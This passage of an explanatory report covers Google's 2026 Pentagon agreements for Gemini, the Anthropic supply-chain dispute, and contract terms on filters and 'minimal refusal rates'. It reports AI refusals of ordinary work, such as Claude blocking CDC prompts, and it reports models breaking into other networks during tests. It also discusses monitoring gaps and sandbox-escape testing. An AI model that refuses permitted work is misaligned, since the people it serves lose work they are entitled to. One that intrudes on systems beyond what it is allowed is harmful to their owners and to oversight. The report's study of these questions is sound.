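These briefings could help Google apply its own safety rules. Google might learn from them roughly what the military wants from Gemini, even on networks whose logs it can't read. But the briefings cover plans, so Google couldn't use them to check what users actually did.

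The companies must also hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to predict the dangers their next models might pose. The Pentagon says the exercises are meant to avoid strategic surprise. Google already looks for dangerous abilities in its models under its Frontier Safety Framework, so it could presumably reuse some of that work. The Intercept quotes no clause that requires Google to share its Framework test results or allows it to withhold a model because of a bad forecast.

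Large parts of the papers are still secret. Later versions of the contracts list additional deliverables, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The Intercept was still waiting for the papers on Google's classified work. It had received one document on OpenAI's classified work, in which a section titled "System Oversight" is fully redacted. The Google papers released so far have no section with that title, but this is only weak evidence that Google has no oversight role, because the section could be in the amendment that the government hasn't released.

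Some of the released pages may not be final. The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts. The Pentagon's lawyer first confirmed that one of the OpenAI documents was the signed version, but the Pentagon later said it was a draft, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The Intercept reports no similar dispute about the Google papers.

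### Criticism and replies

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization that studies the AI industry's power, objected to the risk forecasts. Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told The Intercept that AI companies' forecasts have offered little evidence so far and tend to stress risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She also pointed out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' networks during tests, and questioned whether such companies were fit to help design safeguards. She would prefer that independent experts assess the risks.

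Google has a conflict of interest because it would be describing the dangers of its next model to a customer it hopes will buy it. But Google knows things about its unreleased models that no outsider does, so the Pentagon would probably be worse off without the forecasts. Checks by independent testers would answer much of Khlaaf's criticism, but The Intercept's account of the contracts doesn't mention any.

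Khlaaf also objects to companies deciding what safeguards apply in war, which she considers the state's responsibility. If she is right, stricter AI Principles at Google would not solve the whole problem, because a company would still be setting the limits.

Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the papers seemed to be the first to spell out how closely the laboratories work with the Pentagon. She described engineers helping to build systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The clauses The Intercept quotes support her point about how closely they work together, but are less specific about the purpose, since "intelligence analysis" and "autonomous systems" can include targeting and much else.

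Google, Anthropic and xAI did not comment to The Intercept on their contracts. OpenAI replied that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's replies in the two articles address the disputed OpenAI document but not Khlaaf's criticism of risk forecasting.

### GenAI.mil opens with Gemini

Most Pentagon employees know Gemini from GenAI.mil, a web portal that opened on December 9, 2025. Gemini for Government was its first tool and, for almost nine months, its only commercial chatbot. Google Cloud (2025) announced that it would serve three million civilian and military personnel.

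It is unclear which contract covers GenAI.mil. The prototype agreement dates from July 2025, but a Google spokesperson described the April 2026 agreement as an extension of one from November, according to The Decoder. The portal opened a few weeks after the November agreement, so it may have its own contract, which The Intercept's papers might not include.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all staff to start using the portal immediately. "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day," he wrote. A pop-up on government computers read "I want YOU to use AI", which led one Army office to wonder whether hackers had sent it. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) found that staff had received little guidance beyond a ban on uploading personal data. Some were enthusiastic, while one senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the portal until somebody explained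 what it was for.

GenAI.mil is authorized at IL5, so staff can use it for controlled unclassified information. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), an order from January, forbids entering classified information, health records or information that identifies a person. The ban on identifying information is awkward for an office tool. Early users told DefenseScoop that they wrote performance reviews and award nominations with it, which are normally about a named person. To comply, users would have to remove the identifying details first and put them back afterward.

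In its launch announcement, CDAO said that Gemini checks its answers against Google Search and that this makes errors much less likely. But a defense official told DefenseScoop that the system seemed to draw on stored copies of web pages by default, which the official called "catastrophic for accuracy". The official worried that staff who need verifiable sources might not know they could turn the feature off.

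The stored copies may explain why GenAI.mil offers web search even though Google generally advises agencies to turn off answers based on Google Search. If GenAI.mil searches a copy of the web inside the accredited system, users' questions don't have to go to the public search engine. Google responded to DefenseScoop with a document about how it selects pages for the index, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

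### What staff and agents do with it

Staff can chat with Gemini, upload documents and ask questions about them, or have it research a topic at length. An infantry corporal told DefenseScoop that he had drafted his company's standard procedures with it and that its output included things he hadn't thought of. A reservist who used it for 60-day training plans found the results usable but generic and lacking in military terminology.

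In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which lets employees build agents by describing a task in plain language. Examples in *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) include preparing notes before a meeting and breaking a project into a checklist. Six months later, Google's general guidance still listed its agent-building tool as under review at IL4, so the Pentagon probably approved it separately for GenAI.mil.

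By June, staff had built more than 100,000 agents. It is hard to judge the risk from that number without knowing what the agents can do. An agent that can send messages or change records could cause harm before anyone notices, but one that drafts a checklist for a person to read is hardly different from a chatbot.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said an employee could load the source papers for an annual report to Congress and get a draft, cutting 200 hours of work to five. He described GenAI.mil as a tool for "the average employee", not for troops in US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East.

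Pentagon and OpenAI officials likewise said they didn't want to use the portal's models for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). That is a statement of intent, and the Pentagon also maintains that it should be able to use AI products as it likes. The line between combat and other uses is also blurry, because a battalion's supply plan can be unclassified and still be part of preparing an attack. Google's launch announcement suggested using Gemini for risk assessments in operational planning, and some early users wrote orders with it.

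### How many people use it

In June 2026 Michael said that 1.5 million of the Pentagon's 3.5 million people were "using AI every day", compared with 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) reported the 1.5 million as daily users of GenAI.mil.

The figure was almost certainly a running total of people who had used the portal at least once. Later that month, CDAO wrote that over 1.6 million people "have used" the portal. Earlier counts in the same series include a million "unique users" after two months, announced in the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and 1.2 million "discrete users" in April, according to an official who spoke to DefenseScoop (2026).

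The number of prompts also rules out close to a million daily users in the first months. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported in May that 1.3 million users had sent more than 57 million prompts. That is about 44 prompts per user since December, or some 350,000 a day across the whole Pentagon, so if a million people had logged in every day, most of them would have sent no prompts on an average day.

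The starting figure of 80,000 is also misleading. Michael seems to have meant everyone at the Pentagon who used an AI tool before GenAI.mil became widely available, not the portal's first users. The comparison with 1.5 million is therefore between people who used various older tools and people who had tried a new one at least once. Adoption was still fast, but it is unclear how many of these people use Gemini regularly.

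The total barely changed over the summer. It was almost 1.7 million at the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and the Pentagon was still reporting 1.7 million at the end of August (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). On September 24, Graham (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*) reported a new measure, more than 2 million users in one week. If this counts people who were active that week, it is the first published sign of regular use on this scale. But by then the portal also offered other chatbots, so the figure doesn't show how many people used Gemini.

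### ChatGPT and Grok join the portal

On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok for Government to GenAI.mil, both at IL5. Anthropic's Claude had been on the original list, but a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons kept it out, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

A defense official told Nextgov that he liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text. Competition weakens Google's bargaining position, because if the Pentagon dislikes one supplier's restrictions, it can direct staff to another. An official told Vincent that the Pentagon wanted to avoid depending on any one company.

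Getting ChatGPT ready took from February to August, and a former defense official described the process to Nextgov as arduous. DISA builds the environment for a new model, while the National Security Agency tests security by looking for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. Nextgov doesn't mention a test of whether the model would help a legitimate user do something harmful, which is closer to what Google's Framework covers.

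### What Google and the Pentagon can see

Like the civilian agencies' version, Gemini on GenAI.mil runs in Google's own cloud, so Google has the technical means to monitor prompts. Google's clearest public promise about these prompts is that it never uses them to train its public models. Google could keep that promise and still store prompts, scan them for abuse or let vetted staff read them. It could also use them to train a separate model for the Pentagon, because the promise covers only public models.

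In the first days, several staff members asked where their prompts went, who could read them and whether Google would learn from them. The Pentagon office in charge of GenAI.mil didn't answer detailed questions from DefenseScoop, and Google sent only its document on the search index. Google's published guidance for government customers doesn't settle these points either.

Google also learns about the portal from its users, through regular training sessions and office hours that, according to Kelly, it holds with CDAO. These sessions probably give Google a good idea of ordinary work on GenAI.mil, but someone misusing Gemini is unlikely to mention it there.

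The Pentagon publishes counts of users, prompts and agents, so it must record some activity. The portal also keeps users' past conversations, so at least some of the text stays on a server. Michael said his office does case studies of what people use the tools for, but he didn't explain whether it reads their prompts or asks the users.

An August 2025 memo, *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection* (2025), told the owners of military AI systems to capture and store prompts and answers as potential official records. If GenAI.mil follows it, an investigator could read an employee's conversations long afterward. But the memo predates the portal, and the Marine Corps order on GenAI.mil doesn't mention logging or monitoring. The order makes users responsible for checking the answers and for anything they produce with them.

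Michael compared the risk of misuse to that of a web browser, which employees can also use to look for things that Pentagon policy forbids. The comparison works for an employee who searches for something inappropriate, but less well for one who wants help writing malicious code, because a browser can only find code that somebody has already published, while Gemini might write new code.

Having three suppliers also makes it harder for any one company to notice misuse. If Gemini refuses an employee's request, the employee can now try it on ChatGPT or Grok in the same portal. Google would presumably have a record of only the refusal, and the other company of only the second attempt. The Pentagon could connect the two if it keeps the text of both exchanges and someone compares them.

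## The April 2026 agreement on classified use

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon began talks with Anthropic about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, but it insisted on a contract term that Anthropic would not accept. By the time Google agreed to supply Gemini for classified work in April 2026, the Pentagon wanted that term in all its AI contracts, and Google had seen what happened to Anthropic after it refused.

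### The dispute with Anthropic

According to the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic wrote a looser usage policy for the Pentagon than for the public. By January 2026 the policy permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets by itself.

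For GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous attacks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael that surveillance law was not written for what AI can now do, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous attacks. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so other suppliers would face the same demand.

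Two incidents added to Michael's distrust. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but Michael still wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

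On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the term. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that Claude is a danger, while invoking the Act implies that it is essential. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formalized on March 3.

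Anthropic had little practical power to control how the Pentagon used Claude or to enforce the two bans. The district court found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. The government version of Claude had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

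### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon relied on two statutes with different definitions of a supply-chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

The statute in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin sided with Anthropic in a preliminary ruling on March 26. On August 27 she set the designation aside. She ruled that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition, that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, and that it should have had a hearing first. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin was skeptical of that too,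 partly because Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The other case, brought under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny its function. On April 8 the judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. They weighed the financial harm to one company against the harm of having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

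On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to prevent national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

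The majority did not require a bad motive. In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no way to switch off a delivered model, but this did not help its case, because the Pentagon would eventually need a newer version and Anthropic would decide how to train it.

Katsas also rejected the free speech claim that Lin had accepted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints his argument that the Pentagon turned against Anthropic only when the company refused the "all lawful uses" term. He noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025, and that the Pentagon had responded by giving it a contract.

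In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She thought it meant deliberate subversion and deception, not limits that a supplier announces in advance. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat. Henderson's reading seems more natural for a law about sabotage, but the words "any person" make this statute broader than the one in the California case. The majority said it did not dispute Lin's reading of that narrower law.

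Both rulings therefore stand for now, and the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude under the 2018 law. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

### What the ruling means for other suppliers

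Google also trains Gemini to refuse some requests. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulating its design to deny its function, the Pentagon could make the same case against any AI company. The 2018 law requires the head of an agency to determine in writing that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority let Hegseth make a "clean break" with Anthropic instead of examining each use of Claude, so the second requirement may not protect suppliers much.

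Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic similarly argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a comment from a technology trade association, criticizes the ruling for adding to contractors' uncertainty.

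The case was about restrictions, not monitoring, because Anthropic couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts. But the 2018 law's definition also mentions the risk that someone may "extract data" or "surveil" the use of a product. The Pentagon could argue that this wording applies to a supplier that insisted on reading classified prompts to look for misuse. No court has ruled on this, and monitoring that the Pentagon had agreed to would be much easier to defend.

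The Pentagon can change its mind, though, so a supplier that negotiates a limit today can't be sure that the Pentagon will accept the same limit at renewal. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an award worth up to $200 million while both of Anthropic's bans were in force, and only later treated the company's insistence on them as a threat.

The majority's reasoning couldn't have influenced Google's agreement, which came five months earlier. But Google signed 19 days after the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion, when it was already clear that a company that refused could lose far more than one contract. No public evidence shows how much this affected Google's decision.

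### What is known about Google's agreement

A source told Bloomberg Government that Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. on Monday, April 27, 2026. A Pentagon official confirmed that there was a deal, and Google confirmed that it had amended an existing contract. Neither the Pentagon nor Google has published the text.

The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms, citing one anonymous person familiar with the matter. Other outlets mostly repeated its account. The broadest term, "all lawful use", has some separate support. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites a source who confirmed it, and GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes*, a news digest, attributes nearly the same phrase to several people with knowledge of the deal. The other three terms rest on The Information's source alone.

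The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* says the deal has no exceptions for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, while other reports quote a sentence about those uses. Both accounts could be fair if the sentence has no legal force.

### The reported terms

The phrase "any lawful government purpose" permits the Pentagon any use that is legal. The Pentagon's own lawyers would decide first whether a use was lawful. A court could disagree, but only if someone learned of the classified use and challenged it. The reports mention no procedure for Google to ask for the legal reasoning or dispute it.

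The term also makes the protections in Google's contract depend on how strong the law is. Amodei objected that the law on mass surveillance has gaps. Suppose a Pentagon office buys phone location records for an American city and asks Gemini to list everyone who attended a protest. If the office's lawyers conclude that it may buy and analyze the records, this term allows the request.

The agreement reportedly includes a sentence about domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, with the wording "is not intended for, and should not be used for". The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, concluded that this wording carries no legal weight. It marks such uses of Gemini as unwelcome, but the Pentagon wouldn't breach the contract by going ahead with them.

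Bullock is probably right about the quoted words. Contracts normally impose a duty with "shall not" or "will not", and "should not" reads more like advice. But he was commenting on a fragment, and another part of the agreement could give the words more force. Even a statement of intent might help a Pentagon lawyer who wanted to advise against a project.

The qualification at the end of the sentence, "without appropriate human oversight", weakens it still further. It is unclear whether this applies only to autonomous weapons or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, the office with the location records could have an analyst check the list of protesters and then say it had followed even the advice.

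The qualification is vague for weapons too. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute at New York University, said that appropriate oversight need not require a person to make a decision after a target is identified and before the weapon is fired. An officer might approve a type of target in the morning and let drones attack anything that matches it for the rest of the day. The Pentagon would judge whether that is appropriate, unless the unpublished text defines the word.

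According to The Decoder, the agreement does not give Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". This closely resembles language from the dispute with Anthropic, which Hegseth accused in a February 27 post of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

This term imposes no duty on either side, but it makes it harder for Google to claim that the "should not" sentence gives it a right to stop a use. Because of the word "lawful," Google has not given up the right to object to an illegal decision. To object, it would need to know about the decision and show that it was illegal, probably against the advice of the Pentagon's lawyers.

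It is less clear how the term applies when the model refuses a request. If an officer asks Gemini to rank targets and it declines, Google has exercised no right under the contract, but the officer doesn't get the ranking. The last reported term gives the Pentagon a way to deal with such refusals.

**Adjusting safety settings and filters.** In *Google’s updated Pentagon deal uses Gemini for ‘any lawful government purpose’*, Schoon quotes a requirement that Google "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request". This is the only reported term that clearly obliges anyone to do something. If Google declined a request, the Pentagon could accuse it of breaking the agreement.

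How much Google concedes here depends on what "settings and filters" means. Google may have agreed only to give technical help with the configurable filters that ordinary cloud customers already control, or the term may also cover the fixed ones. The quoted words do not mention retraining the model, so Gemini could still refuse some requests even if Google removed every filter.

The Pentagon has legitimate reasons to want this term. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose job is to study diseases, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Military users could run into similar refusals with Gemini. But the term as reported isn't limited to such cases and doesn't require the Pentagon to give a reason.

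None of the press accounts mentions a remedy for Google, such as a right to suspend access or end the agreement if the Pentagon used Gemini for mass surveillance. Google may have a general right to terminate, but if the "should not" sentence creates no duty, Google would need grounds other than a breach of that sentence.

### How OpenAI's terms differ

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. Unlike Google, OpenAI published part of the text, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The table compares the two agreements with Anthropic's earlier policy.

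| Subject | Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses that the policy does not prohibit | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Domestic surveillance | Mass surveillance of Americans prohibited | Intentional surveillance of Americans prohibited | "Should not", perhaps only without human oversight |
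| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited | Prohibited where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not", without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety filters | A monitor that could not block anything | OpenAI has "full discretion" | Google helps adjust them on request |
| Supplier's view of use | No direct view | OpenAI runs classifiers and has cleared staff involved | Unknown |

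The contracts differ most clearly on surveillance. Under language the two sides added by March 2, OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban covers deliberate tracking with data the government has bought. The office that wanted a list of protesters would therefore breach OpenAI's contract, but probably not Google's. OpenAI also said Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services. No similar exclusion is publicly known for Google.

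OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons is weaker than it first appears, because it applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to the rules as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limit. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for one directive on autonomous weapons, but in a sentence about testing them. The sentence containing the ban refers to policy in general, without a date.

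The company also argued that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud, not on the weapon. That rules out a drone with the model on board, but a model in a data center could still pick targets and send the coordinates over a network. Google hasn't announced even this restriction for Gemini, and its hardware for Secret work can run in forward locations.

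OpenAI named termination as its remedy for a breach. If its description of its classifiers and cleared staff is accurate, OpenAI would be more likely than Google to detect one. But The Intercept (2026) objected in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, so outsiders had to trust its account. The same criticism applies more strongly to Google, which has released none of the text of its agreement.

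The agreements also suggest that the Pentagon did not exclude Anthropic over technical control. OpenAI says it can update its filters and enforce its limits during use, which is much more control than Anthropic had over Claude. The Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI, which had agreed to "all lawful purposes", but excluded Anthropic, which had not. Google might therefore have been able to accept the Pentagon's main demand and keep control of its filters. It may have tried to do so and failed, or it may not have asked.

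### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon apparently wanted more from OpenAI than the published terms suggest. An amendment obtained by The Intercept calls for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". Heidy Khlaaf took the phrase to mean few or no safeguards. It could also mean a model that no longer refuses reasonable military questions but still won't help make a nerve agent. The amendment doesn't specify which requests the model should accept.

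OpenAI denied that it had agreed to this. Its spokesperson said the Pentagon proposed the words in a draft, OpenAI rejected them, and the signed version does not include them. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. But in a separate document that both parties signed on February 6, OpenAI accepted an amendment with the same version number as the released one. This doesn't prove that the two had the same wording. The Pentagon had promised to provide the correct version but had not done so when The Intercept published its article in September.

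The February 27 agreement has a section on mission models with the same heading, but the government redacted all of its text. The released papers are therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for but weak evidence of what OpenAI accepted.

The Intercept reported no such phrase in Google's papers. Google's duty to adjust filters could also reduce Gemini's refusals, but a model built for minimal refusals would be a larger change. Google says it is providing its "commercial models".

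### The arguments for Google's terms

Google told Reuters that API access to its commercial models, with "industry-standard practices and terms", was a responsible way to support national security, according to Engadget. It also said it remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. After hundreds of employees had protested, Fortune (2026) reported that Google had told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

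The point about commercial models has some merit, since Google isn't known to be building a special model for targeting. But an API limits only how the Pentagon reaches Gemini, not what it asks Gemini to do. The few known contracts also differ so much that it is hard to say what is standard in the industry. If the standard terms include Google's Prohibited Use Policy, the Pentagon may have more duties than the press reports suggest, though perhaps not if "any lawful government purpose" takes precedence over that policy.

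Google's appeal to a consensus doesn't resolve the main disagreement, because the Pentagon can agree that mass surveillance is wrong and still refuse to let a supplier write that into a contract. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticized his employer for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios. If both sides firmly held the consensus, it would be easy to make binding, so the weak wording suggests that at least one of them wanted to keep some freedom.

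The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and the law should set the limits on military force. Hegseth wrote that the decision belongs to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's side, Thayer (2026) also argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations that depend on its product. Soldiers who rely on a model to plan an evacuation need to know that it will work, and they can't wait for a company executive to approve an exception.

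That is a good argument against real-time approval and against filters that might stop a task halfway, but a weaker one against a fixed written ban. The Pentagon would know about the ban before signing, could plan around it and could use another supplier for the prohibited work. As Lin pointed out, it could also have stopped buying Claude without designating Anthropic a security risk.

The argument about democracy depends on elected lawmakers having set limits. Congress had not passed safeguards for military AI when Google signed, so many of the rules defining lawful use were policies the Pentagon can rewrite itself. Khlaaf and the Pentagon have a point that private companies shouldn't make the rules of war, but until Congress acts, weaker contracts leave more of those rules to the Pentagon, which wants to use the technology.

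### The May 1 announcement

On May 1, 2026, four days after Google signed, the Pentagon named eight AI suppliers for its classified networks, including Google. In February, Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns.

As on GenAI.mil, if one supplier forbids a use, the Pentagon can turn to another. If Google later negotiated a firm ban on surveillance projects, the ban would keep Gemini out of them, but the Pentagon could still pursue them with other capable models unless those were off limits too.

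## How Google's review of military work was tested in 2026

Google turned down a Pentagon project eleven weeks before it agreed to supply Gemini to the Pentagon for classified work. Google doesn't publish its reviews of military contracts, so these two decisions are the best public evidence of how it has applied the AI Principles since it dropped the ban on weapons.

### The drone-swarm contest

In early 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. The software would turn a commander's spoken orders, such as "left", into digital instructions. Google's proposal was among the successful entries, but on February 11 the company told the government it was pulling out. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cited records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

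Google gave the government a different reason, a lack of "resourcing". UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a reprint of the full story, includes a later statement from Google Public Sector that it wanted to focus on projects "where our models are most effective". A spokesperson didn't answer questions about the ethics review.

The records show that Google withdrew after a review, but not what the reviewers concluded. Google had submitted its proposal only a few weeks earlier, and several employees who worked on it were disappointed by the withdrawal. An ethical objection therefore seems a more likely reason than a sudden staff shortage.

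The project's direction was clear from the plan for its later stages, which included "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination". Anthropic had still applied to take part, after deciding that the work didn't cross its own limits on autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon didn't select it. Google may therefore have been stricter about this contest than Anthropic, which the Pentagon later excluded for being too strict. OpenAI, xAI and Palantir were among the companies that stayed in.

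### A contract with no list of uses

The April agreement gave Google's reviewers much less to examine, because it reportedly covers any lawful purpose. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) asks how Google can judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms when it can't know what the uses will be.

Google could answer that it weighs all the likely uses together, most of which are probably paperwork. That is a coherent way to apply a balancing test, but it lets thousands of harmless summaries outweigh a few uses that Google would have rejected if the Pentagon had proposed them separately.

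The Pentagon might even use Gemini for the job that Google declined in February. A contractor on a classified network could connect Gemini to drone-control software, so that an officer's spoken orders become instructions for a swarm. If that is lawful, the reported terms would not prevent it, and the Pentagon could argue that the officer provides the "appropriate human oversight". Gemini could interpret the orders on a server elsewhere, even if models like it are too large and slow to run on a drone, as a DeepMind researcher told Nolan anonymously.

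By refusing the contest, Google avoided building a weapons system itself. It didn't stop others from building one with Gemini.

### What is known about the review

Google describes its review process only in general terms. In October 2026 it told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and the AI Principles, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google Public Sector says it evaluates hundreds of government opportunities a year, but it was describing how it decides what to bid on, not how it reviews ethics.

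Neither statement identifies the reviewers. It is also unclear whether they read the full text of the April agreement, whether any of them have security clearances, and whether they objected. If Google followed the process it described, the agreement passed review.

The drone contest suggests that a review can stop a project before Google signs a contract. Google has much less power afterward, because the reported terms give it no veto over lawful operational decisions. A reviewer without a clearance also couldn't read classified plans. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have little insight into how the Pentagon deploys its models (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*).

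According to Turner, senior managers told him throughout March that Google's leaders cared about these issues and wouldn't sign an "all lawful use" deal. Turner expected the leaders to sign, partly because the Pentagon had given its AI contractors until July 8 to accept such terms. If the managers were sincere, either they didn't know the leaders' plans or the leaders changed their minds within weeks. Google didn't announce the deal to staff, and Turner learned of it late at night from a group chat.

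Turner had written a 25-page proposal for a stronger review. The table compares it with what is known about Google's process.

| Subject | Google's review | Turner's proposed review body |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Not published | Seven seats, filled by Google's chief scientist, with two for Google Cloud |
| Conflicts of interest | Unknown | Members would not review their own deals |
| Time limit | Unknown | The body could delay a deal by at most 10 days |
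| Power | Apparently able to stop a bid | Advice only, which Google's leaders could overrule |
| Disclosure | No public reports on individual contracts | A yearly report to all AI employees would list each time leaders overruled it |

The proposal also included contract language and provided for audits that would respect military secrecy. Turner wanted to allow uses such as missile defense but rule out profiling people not suspected of anything and targeting without human control.

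Turner first suggested that Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, lead the new body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. Turner then wrote to Demis Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate the proposal. Their staff seemed enthusiastic but told Turner that an answer would take months, and Google signed the Pentagon agreement before he had one.

This account gives only one side, and Turner acknowledges there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about. He also agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. The proposal might still have helped, because Google would have had to decide openly whether to give up its conditions or the contract.

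### The letter to Pichai

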